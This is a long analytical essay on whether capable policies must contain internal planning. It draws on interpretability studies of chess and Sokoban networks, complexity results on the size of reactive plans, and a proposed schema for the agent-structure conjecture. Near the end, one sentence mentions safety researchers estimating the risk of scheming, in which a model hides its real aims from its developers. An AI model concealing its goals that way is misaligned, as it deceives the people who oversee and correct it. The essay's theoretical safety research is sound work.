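If look-ahead controlled the network's choices, a solution it found should reach the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that it often doesn't. They studied the same Leela network and read off the move it would play if it stopped after each layer. In a tournament, the moves from the second-to-last layer earned a rating of 1670 and those from the complete network earned 2268, so the last layer greatly improves its play. In some puzzles, however, an earlier layer favored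 the correct move but the final output didn't.

The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier experiments on them. The network still seemed to look ahead. Cutting the same link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and a classifier could identify the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

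About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved sacrificing material, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers had learned to prefer safe moves, which are sensible in most games. To test this, they adjusted the numbers in the second-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The change recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. It also raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, although the network now failed 129 puzzles it had solved before.

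With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment did more than restore moves that look-ahead had already found. It made the network more aggressive, and aggressive moves tend to solve puzzles. The experiment shows that a preference for safety can block correct moves, but not that look-ahead had produced every move the adjustment recovered.

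The planner that the network imitates wouldn't have made these mistakes. On the forgotten puzzles, Leela's training search gave the correct move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits. Distillation had reproduced the planner's usual preferences more reliably than its calculations.

A heuristic can interfere with even a very short calculation, as a case study of the newer Leela network shows. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, and gave a different capture 35.8 percent.

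When the researchers removed a White pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7 percent. Leaving the pawn on the board but disabling the internal feature that detects it had almost the same effect. In another test, they inserted a feature signaling that an opposing rook defends the square where the queen would land. The probability of the winning move fell to 9.3 percent, which is sensible because a rook defending that square could capture the queen.

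The network's choice can therefore depend on both a relevant consequence and an irrelevant pawn. A search that checked every legal move for mate would find this checkmate with or without the pawn. This is one position, and the network solves almost every checkmate in one, so the case shows only that such failures are possible.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7 percent of their features. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel, but the small overlap doesn't establish that it looks ahead along each one.

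### Planning without a teacher, and heuristics without a plan

Internal planning can also develop without a planner to imitate. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. The agent learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, without a built-in model of the game. Its network has a memory and processes each position three times before acting.

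The researchers trained small classifiers on the agent's internal numbers for each square. The classifiers predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, much better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. The predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid. The network built these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced some that turned out to be blocked.

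To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers changed its internal numbers to represent different routes. They report that they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out the new plans. The agent also plays better when it has extra time to compute. Together, these results meet all three conditions for planning. They don't show that the agent could pursue any other goal, since it learned only to put boxes on targets. The account of how it searches also comes mainly from inspecting examples. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues as further evidence of planning in Sokoban.

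The best evidence for heuristics alone comes from arithmetic. According to Sandmann and colleagues, a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues found that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. For example, one heuristic might indicate that an answer lies between 150 and 180, and another that it ends in 6. Together they narrow the answer to three possibilities without either one adding the numbers.

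This complicates Levesque's argument that a system too small to hold a table must really be adding, since a network can combine many partial rules instead. However, such heuristics may fail on numbers unlike those in training, so they may not be the general method Levesque had in mind. Arithmetic also doesn't involve steering an environment, and none of the chess or Sokoban studies above identifies a strong policy that relies on heuristics alone.

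### Three possible results of distillation

A distilled policy could work in three ways. Suppose the correct move in a chess position is to sacrifice a knight, because the opponent must capture it and the player's rook can then give checkmate.

- **Compiled planning.** The network's layers represent the sacrifice, the capture and the checkmate, and it chooses the sacrifice because of where this sequence leads. It does the same in other positions that require calculation.
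- **Heuristics only.** The network recognizes a pattern, such as a trapped king near an open line, that often makes a sacrifice successful. It never represents the checkmate that follows.
- **A mixture.** The network looks ahead in some positions and relies on patterns in others, or does both and lets one override the other.

Which version of the conjecture each result refutes depends on the definition of structure:

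| Inside the policy | If structure means separate, general components (Wentworth) | If structure can be mixed together and has degrees (Dovetail) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled planning | Refutes it | Doesn't refute it |
| Heuristics only | Refutes it | Refutes it |
| A mixture | Refutes it | Depends on how much structure the conclusion requires |

Compiled planning doesn't meet Wentworth's definition because the network doesn't cleanly separate its world model from its search, and its search can't be given a different goal. Even if Leela's network plans perfectly, it can plan only to win at chess, because it has no input for any other goal.

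These verdicts assume that the policy meets the theorem's performance threshold and size limit. The number of bits the heuristics need determines whether a size limit could exclude the second kind of policy without excluding planners. One network of the second kind would not refute Kwa's version or the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and neither would a single lookup table.

The evidence suggests that Leela's older network combines planning with other methods. Information about future moves affects its choices in some puzzles and has much less effect in others, and a preference for safe moves can override a correct solution. This undermines the claim that a strong policy always acts on its plans, but not the weaker claim that strong policies contain some planning. It is still unclear whether Ruoss and colleagues' network plans. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also look ahead,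 because it resembles Leela in design and strength, but similar performance can't establish this.

### Observations that would separate them

Testing a network on unfamiliar positions could distinguish general planning from patterns learned in ordinary games. The variant Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces at the start but leaves almost all the rules unchanged. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss and colleagues' network drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, which suggests that it depends heavily on familiar patterns. But a network could look ahead correctly and still evaluate the resulting positions badly because it had never seen anything like them.

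Accuracy in long puzzles is similarly hard to interpret. A checkmate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides' moves, and Cruz suggests that the older network's limit is near the seventh. The newer Leela network still solves 58 percent of these puzzles. It may be choosing the early moves by pattern, or it may look further ahead than the older network.

A better test would change a move's consequences while leaving the familiar pattern in place. In the knight sacrifice example, a tester could add a distant piece that blocks the rook's checkmate. A network that plans should then reject the sacrifice, while one that only recognizes the trapped king and the open line should still play it. The tester would need many such pairs of positions, because a network could have learned a separate heuristic for blocked lines.

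The tester could then keep the board the same and alter only what the network represents about the third move, so that the checkmate appears to fail. If the network plans, the sacrifice should become less likely. If it uses only heuristics, there should be no representation of the third move to alter, although failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Jenner and colleagues' main experiment comes close to this test, but it copies all the numbers for a square, which can change other information too.

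Finally, researchers would need to repeat these tests on random positions from ordinary games, because puzzles chosen to require look-ahead can't show how often the network uses it. If altering the future move changed the network's choice wherever calculation mattered, that would support compiled planning. If it did so only in certain types of position, that would support a mixture and show where the planning occurs. Researchers would also have to check the final output, since the forgotten puzzles show that a network can find the right move and still play another.

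## Estimating how large a policy becomes without planning

It is hard to count the bits that good chess heuristics need. For some simpler environments, researchers have shown that a policy almost certainly needs an enormous description if it must choose every action quickly and never fail. A small policy can be enough if it is allowed to be slow or to fail sometimes.

### The dispute over universal plans

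A classical plan starts from one particular state, so it may be useless as soon as something unexpected happens. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed running a planner in advance to produce a suitable reaction to every situation a robot might meet, and called the result a universal plan. The robot would then only have to observe its situation and carry out the stored reaction.

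Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that the store would be far too large. He treated a universal plan as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two binary signals into one. Suppose a robot has n binary sensors and only has to decide whether to act. There are 2ⁿ combinations of readings, and either answer could be right for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans. There are 16 types of gate, and each gate's inputs and the final output can come from any sensor or gate. The number of circuits with g gates is therefore at most

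16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

The number of circuits can match the number of plans only if g grows roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. The formula gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

Ginsberg expected interesting problems to be this hard. One of his examples was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake", starting from any of more than 362,880 arrangements. Another was chess, where moving one piece by a square can change the best move. (The chess networks in the previous section suggest that he was too pessimistic about good play, though not necessarily about perfect play.)

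Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies to arbitrary functions. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman expected the relationship between perception and action to have structure too.

Chapman supported this with a program called Blockhead, which copies a stack of labeled blocks. It keeps track of the scene with five visual markers, one of which marks the next block to copy. Blockhead finds another block with the same label, moves a marker to the top of that block's pile, and puts the block there on the table. It repeats this until the block it needs is clear, then adds that block to the new stack and moves on to the next one. Blockhead never represents the unwanted blocks, because their identities don't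 matter. Chapman ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. The decision-making circuit has 152 gates.

Those 152 gates don't include the visual system, which does much of the computation. In Chapman's program, the visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. The markers also give Blockhead a memory, so it isn't a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense. But neither the circuit nor the number of markers has to grow when someone adds blocks, so the example shows that a policy doesn't have to be enormous to handle an enormous number of situations.

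Schoppers calculated in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) that a plan for w unstructured states should grow in proportion to w/log w. With N blocks there are about N^N states, but his actual universal plans grew only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729. The difference comes from rules with variables, which can refer to "the block on top of this one" without naming it.

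Ginsberg's count is correct, and he had conceded that a structured plan could be much smaller. He objected that nobody had shown that the plans robots need have such a structure. Counting all possible functions can't settle whether they do. There are fewer than 2^100,001 planners of up to 100,000 bits, so the policies they compute are a minute fraction of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans once n is larger than about 17. Each of these policies already has a short description, the planner that computes it, but counting doesn't show whether any of them also has a short description that runs fast.

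Universal plans were meant to save time. Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) describes them as an example of "the classic time-space trade-off", because storing reactions takes space but saves the time needed to work them out. In his reply, Ginsberg distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from those that only store some results of earlier planning. His criticism was of the first kind.

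### A policy for every logical formula

Showing that no small, fast policy exists requires an environment with simple rules in which the right action is hard to find. Such an environment can be built from logical formulas. Each formula has n variables, which can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". A formula is *satisfiable* if some choice of values makes every clause true.

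Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, turned these formulas into a planning environment. Its state is a set of switches that are either on or off:

- Each variable has two switches, one for "true" and one for "false". The policy can turn on only one of them, and can't undo the choice.
- Each of the 8n³ possible clauses has one switch. The policy can turn it on once the values chosen make that clause true.
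- At the start, the variables have no values, and the switches for clauses that don't belong to the formula are already on. The starting state therefore displays the formula.
- The goal is to turn on every clause switch.

The rules are short and are the same for every formula with n variables, but the policy can still make an irreversible mistake that is hard to foresee. Suppose four of the clauses contain "not x₁" and differ only in whether x₂ and x₃ are negated. If the policy makes x₁ true, one of these clauses will be false whatever values it gives x₂ and x₃, which can't be worked out from any one clause alone.

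A short program can avoid such mistakes by exhaustive search. It checks every combination of values against the clauses and carries out one that works. But 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Could a policy be both small and fast? Computer scientists call a quantity *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Suppose that for every n there is a policy π_n with a polynomial description length that chooses each action in polynomial time and reaches the goal from every satisfiable formula. The policies for different values of n may be completely unrelated, and it doesn't matter how anyone would find them. They would give a fast method for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable:

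1. Take any formula with n variables, simulate the environment from the corresponding starting state, and let π_n act.
2. Every permitted action turns on a switch, and nothing turns one off. With 8n³ + 2n switches, the run ends within that many actions. For 100 variables, this is about 8 million.
3. If π_n reaches the goal, the values it chose satisfy the formula.
4. If it doesn't, the formula is unsatisfiable, because π_n succeeds on every satisfiable one.

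Each action takes polynomial time and there are polynomially many actions, so the whole run takes polynomial time.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A fast method for satisfiability, which is in NP, would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. The class P/poly contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time when given a polynomial-length "advice" string that depends only on the size of the input. Here π_n is the advice, since it depends only on n. If the supposed policies existed, all of NP would therefore be in P/poly.

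Nobody has proved that this is impossible, but Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that it would have a surprising consequence. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether there is a y with some property. Two harder kinds of problem involve a property that depends on both x and y. In one, we must decide whether *for every* x there is a y with the property, and in the other, whether there is a single y that has the property for every x. These two kinds make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every".

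If the supposed policies existed, the two kinds of second-level problem would be equivalent. For each x, the requirement on y can be written as a formula, so a policy that satisfies formulas can find y. Then "for every x there is a suitable y" would be true exactly when "there is a policy that finds a suitable y for every x" is. The second statement begins with "there is", and the policy is short enough to count as a y. Applying this repeatedly would reduce every higher level to the second. Complexity theorists widely believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse in this way, and if they are right, the policies can't exist.

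Memory doesn't help, because the simulation can carry a polynomial amount of it from one action to the next. Jonsson and Bäckström suggested giving policies access to random numbers, and *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) took up a randomized approach. But coin tosses alone don't make a small, fast policy possible here. Suppose a policy reaches the goal with probability at least one half from every satisfiable formula. The chance that it fails 8n³ + 1 times in a row on a given formula is at most 2^−(8n³ + 1), and there are only 2^(8n³) formulas. By the same argument as for the fixed lists of moves in mazes, some list of coin tosses works for every satisfiable formula, and this list is short enough to include in the advice.

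The theorem describes how policy size grows with n, so it doesn't give a minimum size for any particular n. For example, it doesn't rule out a fast million-bit policy that succeeds on every satisfiable formula with 100 variables.

### Small or fast

Jonsson and Bäckström also prove that, in any environment of this kind, a policy can easily meet either requirement alone. If the policy only has to be fast, it can store the best action for every state in a decision tree and check the switches one by one. For 100 variables, the tree would be about 8 million levels deep, and the number of formulas it must cover has about 2.4 million digits. If the policy only has to be small, it can run a planner before each action and carry out only the first step of the plan.

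A policy that replans like this has to find the *shortest* plan each time, or it may never finish. Suppose a robot's goal is to press a button, and the position of a nearby lever doesn't matter. Its planner returns "lower the lever, then press the button" when the lever is up, and "raise the lever, then press the button" when it is down. Either plan would work if the robot carried it out in full, but a robot that replans after the first step moves the lever forever.

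In the formula environment, failures on unsatisfiable formulas don't count against the policy, because no policy could succeed on them. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, constructed a related environment in which every starting state has a solution. The first action commits the policy to showing either that the formula is satisfiable or that it isn't. For a satisfiable formula, the rest of the plan sets the variables and verifies each clause. For an unsatisfiable one, it goes through every combination of values and identifies a clause that each combination makes false. The plan for an unsatisfiable formula takes 17 actions with three variables and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ with 100.

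The first action reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. So if one algorithm could quickly produce the actions of some plan for every solvable problem, P would equal NP, where P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without advice. Bäckström and Jonsson report that a separate small, fast representation for each problem also seems unlikely to exist in general.

A long plan doesn't always need a long description. Suppose a counter has 30 binary digits, all 0, and the goal is to turn them all into 1s by adding one at a time. The plan has more than a billion actions. But if aₖ is the action that turns digit k into a 1 and resets the digits to its right, a short recipe can generate the whole plan:

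M₁ = a₁, M₂ = M₁ a₂ M₁, M₃ = M₂ a₃ M₂, and so on up to M₃₀

These named sequences, called macros, compress many exponentially long plans, though Bäckström and Jonsson prove that they can't compress every plan.

Now suppose that each action also leaves a lamp on or off, and that the lamp doesn't matter. There are then 2^(2ⁿ − 1) optimal plans for n digits, and almost none of them has a short description, because the lamp's sequence is usually patternless. With 30 digits, describing a typical optimal plan takes about a billion bits, while describing the plan that always leaves the lamp off takes a few lines. Estimates of how large a policy must be should use the shortest policy that performs well, because the length of a particular successful policy may come mostly from choices that made no difference.

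### Simple rules with complicated solutions

In the environments above, planning can take exponentially long. Results from reinforcement learning compare models, policies and value functions in environments where planning may be faster. A value function gives the expected total reward from following a policy, starting either from a state or from a particular action in that state.

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) describes an environment whose state is a number between 0 and 1. The first action doubles the number and drops any whole part, which in binary moves every digit one place to the left. The second action does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. The reward is 1 whenever the first binary digit is 1, minus a small penalty for using the second action.

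With H = 4 and the state 0.10100, the first action gives 0.0100 and the second gives 0.0101. The extra 1 reaches the front three steps later and earns a reward. The best policy uses the second action exactly when digit H + 1, here the fifth, is 0. The range from 0 to 1 divides into 32 equal intervals. The fifth digit is constant within each interval and changes from one to the next, so the policy has 32 pieces. In general, the policy has 2^(H + 1) pieces, while a graph of the environment's response to either action has at most three.

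Dong and colleagues prove that a piecewise linear policy needs exponentially many pieces to earn even 92 percent of the best reward. A network with a fixed number of layers must therefore be exponentially wide to reach that reward.

Looking ahead reduces the number of pieces a policy has to store. If it tries every sequence of k actions and evaluates the final states with a stored function, that function needs only 2^(H − k + 1) pieces. For H = 30, this gives:

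| Steps of look-ahead | Pieces in the stored function | Action sequences to try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 billion | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2,048 | 1.05 million |
| 30 | 2 | 1.07 billion |

Each extra step halves the size of the stored function and doubles the number of sequences, so the policy trades memory for time at a constant rate.

However, a different kind of program avoids this trade-off. For H = 30, it can multiply the state by 2³¹ and use the second action if the integer part is even. This reactive rule fits on one line and always chooses the best action without looking ahead. Dong and colleagues' result excludes shallow networks of moderate size, but a limit on description length would not exclude this rule.

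They also found complicated solutions in randomly generated environments with a horizon of ten steps and at most four pieces in the response to each action. With one method of generating them, 8.6 percent of 1,000 environments had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. With another, designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7 percent had policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

In one of these environments, the optimal policy had 765 pieces and the value function about 40,000. A standard learning algorithm with 16,384 hidden neurons failed to find a near-optimal policy, but adding three steps of planning with a learned model was enough to reach one. A two-layer network of that width can represent up to 16,385 pieces, which is too few for the exact value function but far more than the policy needs. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's limited capacity, but the network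 could have represented a near-optimal policy, so the failure shows at most that this way of training didn't find one.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, measure size using circuits with a fixed number of layers. In their introductory example, the state is a row of n bits. Each action flips two bits, and the reward comes when all the bits are 0. A small circuit can predict the next state, because each bit changes only if it is one of the two that the action selects.

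Calculating the value of a state is harder. Switching two lamps at a time never changes whether the number of lit lamps is even or odd, so a policy can reach the reward only if the number is even. Distinguishing even from odd is called the *parity* problem, and Furst and colleagues proved in 1984 that no circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can solve it. Such circuits can therefore compute the model but not the value function.

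The best policy is much simpler than the value function. It switches off the first two lit lamps. A small circuit with a fixed number of layers can find them, since the first has no lit lamp before it and the second has exactly one. If the number of lit lamps is odd, no action can lead to the reward, so the choice doesn't matter and the policy never has to work out whether the number is even. The value function is hard to compute only because the circuit is so shallow. For 1,000 lamps, 999 two-input gates in ten layers can determine whether the number is even.

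Zhu and colleagues extend their result to a broader class of environments. They also report that networks in simulated robot tasks approximated the environment's transitions and rewards with consistently lower error than they approximated the optimal value function. These results may help explain why learning a model often takes less data. But a policy can choose well without calculating any values, so the results don't show that a policy without a planner must be large.

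### Limiting length and running time together

A theorem that limits only description length allows any amount of computation. A program could generate its own chess games, label the positions with a planner, train a network on the labels, and then play using only the network. It could be far shorter than the 1.1-gigabyte network that imitates Stockfish. A theorem that limits only running time allows the decision tree that stores every answer. A theorem therefore has to limit both description length and time per action, and count any preparation as part of that time.

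Like the length limit, the time limit must be loose enough to allow an actual agent. In the formula environment, polynomial limits on both length and time exclude even planners. Jonsson and Bäckström point out that if an algorithm can find shortest plans in polynomial time, it provides a small, fast policy, so no argument of this kind can exclude such policies where planning is that easy. These proofs depend only on what a policy computes and how quickly, so they can't distinguish a planner from another program of the same size and speed that makes the same choices.

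If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, a small policy that succeeds on every satisfiable formula must sometimes compute for a very long time before it acts, so it can't be a short reactive rule or a network that chooses each action in a single quick pass. This doesn't show that the policy spends the time searching through plans. For example, if each clause instead required an odd number of its variables to be true, the policy could solve the clauses like simultaneous equations, eliminating one variable at a time, without trying combinations of values. That method doesn't need a long computation, but it shows that a calculation can find a plan without comparing alternatives.

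### Typical cases and approximate success

The conditional proof assumes that the policy succeeds on *every* satisfiable formula. The proof doesn't cover a policy that fails on one in a million, and it doesn't show how common the hard formulas are. Many formulas are easy. A random choice of values makes a clause with three different variables true with probability 7/8. If a formula has 20 such clauses with no variables in common, a random choice satisfies all of them about 7 percent of the time, so a policy that can check its guesses before acting needs about 14 guesses on average. Jonsson and Bäckström mention GSAT, a randomized method for satisfying formulas that had performed well in experiments.

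Partial credit makes the task easier still. If the score is the share of true clauses, a policy that sets each variable by a coin toss averages 87.5 percent without reading the formula. A theorem that relies on this environment therefore needs a score that counts only complete success, and enough hard formulas to affect the result.

In block stacking, whether a simple policy is good enough depends on how many moves the threshold allows. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. According to Jonsson and Bäckström, Bart Selman showed in 1994 that for some goals no small, fast policy can always produce a shortest plan, unless NP is contained in P/poly. But a simple rule can solve the problem by moving every misplaced block to the table and then building the required stacks. Each misplaced block moves at most twice,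 and any plan has to move it at least once, so the rule never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves. It therefore meets a threshold of twice the minimum, but not one that always requires the shortest plan.

Ginsberg limited his claim in a similar way. He said he would not argue against preparing for all reasonably likely contingencies, and he accepted approximate universal plans for tasks such as locomotion. The theorem about 92 percent of the best reward is more robust to small errors, but it applies to one artificial environment and one kind of network. Dong and colleagues also looked for realistic environments in which a large enough network could not represent a good policy. They found none among the tasks they tried, which included controlling a simulated humanoid and turning a cube in a robot hand. In these tasks, planning helped the policy learn from less data but didn't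 improve its final performance.

In some environments the policy is simpler than the dynamics. Dong and colleagues note that part of the state can be arbitrarily hard to predict while the reward depends only on the rest. Suppose a heated room has a window overlooking a waterfall, and the state includes the position of every drop. A complete model would be enormous, but a thermostat can ignore the waterfall and keep the room at 20 degrees with a rule of a few bits. If a planner contains the complete model, removing it makes the policy smaller, so any size limit that allows the planner also allows the thermostat.

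## Combining the conditions in one statement

Each counterexample adds a condition to the naive claim that agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure. With all the conditions included, the claim becomes a schema, which nobody has proved. It becomes a conjecture with a definite truth value only when someone specifies the numbers, the tests and the definition of structure.

**Schema.** Fix a programming language and a collection of tests, each consisting of an environment and a goal. Consider all policies that

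- are at most L bits long;
- use at most C steps of computation per action, including any preparation;
- have an average regret of at most d over the tests.

Every one of these policies, or all but a small share of them, has structure S.

The tests have to meet five requirements:

1. They contain so many distinct situations that a list of the right actions would be longer than L bits.
2. No fixed sequence of actions passes, and the same observation sometimes calls for different actions in different environments.
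3. Delay and wrong turns lower the score, and the policy can find evidence that helps to avoid them.
4. Goals have up to n sub-goals in sequence, and some of them combine several different transitions.
5. Each possible answer is better by at least γ in at least a share η of the tests, and d is lower than η × 4γ/(1 + 2γ), the least regret a constant policy can have.

Suppose that L is 200,000 bits, d is 10 percent, γ and η are both 0.3, and there are 500,000 situations with four equally common actions. These numbers admit the 100,000-bit planner and exclude both a table of the right actions and any policy that always gives the same answer. The counterexamples then fare as follows:

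| Counterexample | Result under the schema |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | The length limit removes it |
| Wall-follower | Mazes with loops remove it |
| Random walk | The penalty for delay removes it |
| Universal traversal sequence | The ban on fixed sequences removes it |
| Bacterium that follows sugar | Decoys that its one measurement can't detect remove it |
| Bomb, pathogen, automated exploit | Environments that adapt or call for different actions remove them |
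| Controller that never changes its action | Clear margins and a low enough d remove it |
| Policy for goals about the next state | Goal depth removes it |
| Policy that stores only switching points | Goals that combine several transitions remove it |
| Short rules for a task with a simple solution | Remains |
| Distilled policy that plans internally | Remains, but refutes the schema only if S requires separate parts |
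| Distilled policy that uses only heuristics | Remains if the heuristics fit within L and C |

If a short rule solves a task, no choice of numbers can exclude that rule, so the tests have to leave out such tasks. They must be too hard for every small, fast policy without the structure, but easy enough for a planner to pass. The size results don't provide such a test. In Jonsson and Bäckström's formula environment, limits that exclude unstructured policies exclude planners too, and in Dong and colleagues' environment, a one-line rule is optimal.

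### Making sure that an agent can pass

The limits C and d need the same check as the length limit. At least one actual agent has to meet all three limits at once, because otherwise the schema is true but doesn't apply to any actual agent.

Tightening one condition can make the agent fail another. Suppose a maze starts with two identical corridors, each ten moves long, with the exit at the end of one. Each move reduces the value of success by 1 percent. A policy written for this maze scores 0.90. An agent that doesn't know the maze picks the wrong corridor half the time, which makes it take 30 moves instead of ten, so it averages 0.82. Its regret is 9 percent however well it plans, so setting d at 5 percent would exclude every agent that has to explore. To avoid this, the tester can measure regret against the best policy that also starts without knowing the maze.

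An agent doesn't have to explore if its program already contains the relevant facts, but storing them makes the program longer. According to the formula of Harwood and colleagues, an optimal policy for 60,000 states and four actions carries 120,000 bits of information about its environment, whether it maximizes total reward over a fixed time, discounted reward or average reward. If someone draws the environment at random, all 2^120,000 possible policies are equally likely to be optimal. Fewer than 2^100,001 programs have 100,000 bits or less, so the chance that one of them computes the optimal policy is below 2^−19,999.

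This calculation assumes that an action's effect in one state doesn't help predict its effect in another. In everyday environments, pushing a door does much the same thing in every room, so a good policy can be far shorter. If a tester makes the environments less regular so that short rules fail, the agent also has to be longer, and the tester has to raise L.

Adding states can even make a test easier. Nayebi's theorem on fully observed environments averages regret over all transitions and all limits on the number of successes. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible results of an action sum to 1, so the average transition has a probability of 0.05. If there are many attempts, a policy that always bets that the number of successes will not exceed the limit is wrong for only about 5 percent of the limits. With 1,000 states, it is wrong for about 0.1 percent.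 The theorem is still true, but we can infer almost nothing from low regret, because a constant policy has it too.

The tester can fix this by choosing the limits more carefully. For a transition with probability 0.05 and 100 attempts, the limits should run from 0 to 10 rather than 0 to 100. The better bet is then "more" for five of the limits and "at most" for the other six.

### The order of the limits

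In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, ε is the most by which a passing policy can fall short of full agent structure. Altair offers three versions of the claim that ε goes to zero, where T is the number of steps:

- for every L, as T grows and d shrinks together;
- for every L and d, as T grows;
- for every L and T, as performance improves.

(He writes the first limit with the shortfall going to infinity, but he defines it as the distance from ideal performance, so it should go to zero.)

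The lookup table is a counterexample to the last version. With ten observations and four actions, a complete table for four steps is shorter than the 100,000-bit planner and can copy the best policy exactly, so no performance requirement can exclude it at T = 4. The second version fails because "every d" includes values so high that a policy can pass by always taking the same action.

That leaves the first version, where the result can depend on how fast d shrinks compared with how fast T grows. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to identify its environment and then acts perfectly, so its regret over T steps is 20/T. Suppose also that a simple learning rule without a planner wastes 2,000 steps before it acts perfectly, so its regret is 2,000/T.

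| Permitted regret | Agent | Simple learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| d = 10/T | Never passes | Never passes |
| d = 40/T | Always passes | Never passes |
| d = 1/√T | Passes from T = 400 | Passes from T = 4 million |

If d = 10/T and no policy learns faster than the agent, no policy passes, so the claim is empty. If d = 40/T, longer runs separate the agent from the rule. If d = 1/√T, the rule also passes once T is large enough, so ε doesn't go to zero. This is a simple case of a problem Altair warned about: a limit in several variables may not exist because it depends on the path. A theorem should therefore state d as a function of T.

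The same problem arises if the length limit L also grows. With L fixed at 100,000 bits, the complete table is too long once T reaches five steps, but if L grows as 2.3 × 10^T bits, the table fits at every T. Altair also considers letting the environment class grow, or scoring increasingly distant parts of the environment. Each addition makes the order of the limits matter more.

### Every policy or most policies

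The schema with "most" is closer to the "very likely" in Kwa's conclusion, which johnswentworth quotes. A single counterexample does not refute it, but the schema requires a way to draw policies at random.

The simplest way is to toss a coin for each bit, in a language where the program itself shows where it ends. A particular program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. Throw away every program that fails the tests. Among those that remain,

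odds against structure = (sum of 2^−ℓ over programs without S) ÷ (sum of 2^−ℓ over programs with S)

Suppose the only structured policy that passes takes 100,000 bits, and the unstructured ones take 101,000. Each unstructured policy is 2^1,000 times less likely than the structured one, but there may be many of them. If there are 2^990, together they come up about a thousandth as often as the structured policy, but if there are 2^1,010, they come up about a thousand times as often. So for most passing policies to be structured, it isn't enough that the shortest one is. The number of unstructured policies also has to grow more slowly with length than their individual probabilities fall.

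Counting can also work against the conjecture. In loop-free mazes, a random draw is 2^99,984 times more likely to produce the 16-bit wall-follower than a particular 100,000-bit planner. Replacing "every" with "most" in the schema keeps long, contrived counterexamples from refuting it, but makes short ones more damaging.

The choice of language matters even more here than it did for the length limit, because the odds depend exponentially on differences in length. If translating between two languages takes 10,000 bits, an advantage of 1,000 bits in one could be a disadvantage in the other. Kwa also expects the probability of structure to approach one as the size of the model grows. In this calculation, raising L while keeping the tests fixed only adds longer programs, and the odds settle at some value that needn't favor structure. For the probability to approach one, the tests have to become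 harder as well.

Developers choose a network with a fixed number of parameters and adjust those parameters in many small steps, rather than drawing programs by tossing coins and discarding the failures. All networks of the same design take up the same number of bits, so one would have to count parameter settings instead of comparing program lengths. Even then, a rare kind of network could be easier to reach in small steps than a common kind, because each of the rare kind's heuristics improves the score separately. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* notes that safety researchers already argue informally about how many networks of each kind there are, for example when estimating the risk of *scheming*, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Altair hopes that work on agent structure will make these arguments formal, which would require assigning each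 policy a probability that reflects how training finds it.

### A planner that never stores a world model

The schema also needs a definition of S. In the comments under johnswentworth's post, Alex Flint describes a planner that shows how much depends on it. It starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

1. Sample a number of world models.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. For each model, change the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it most if that model were true. Make larger changes for models with higher scores.

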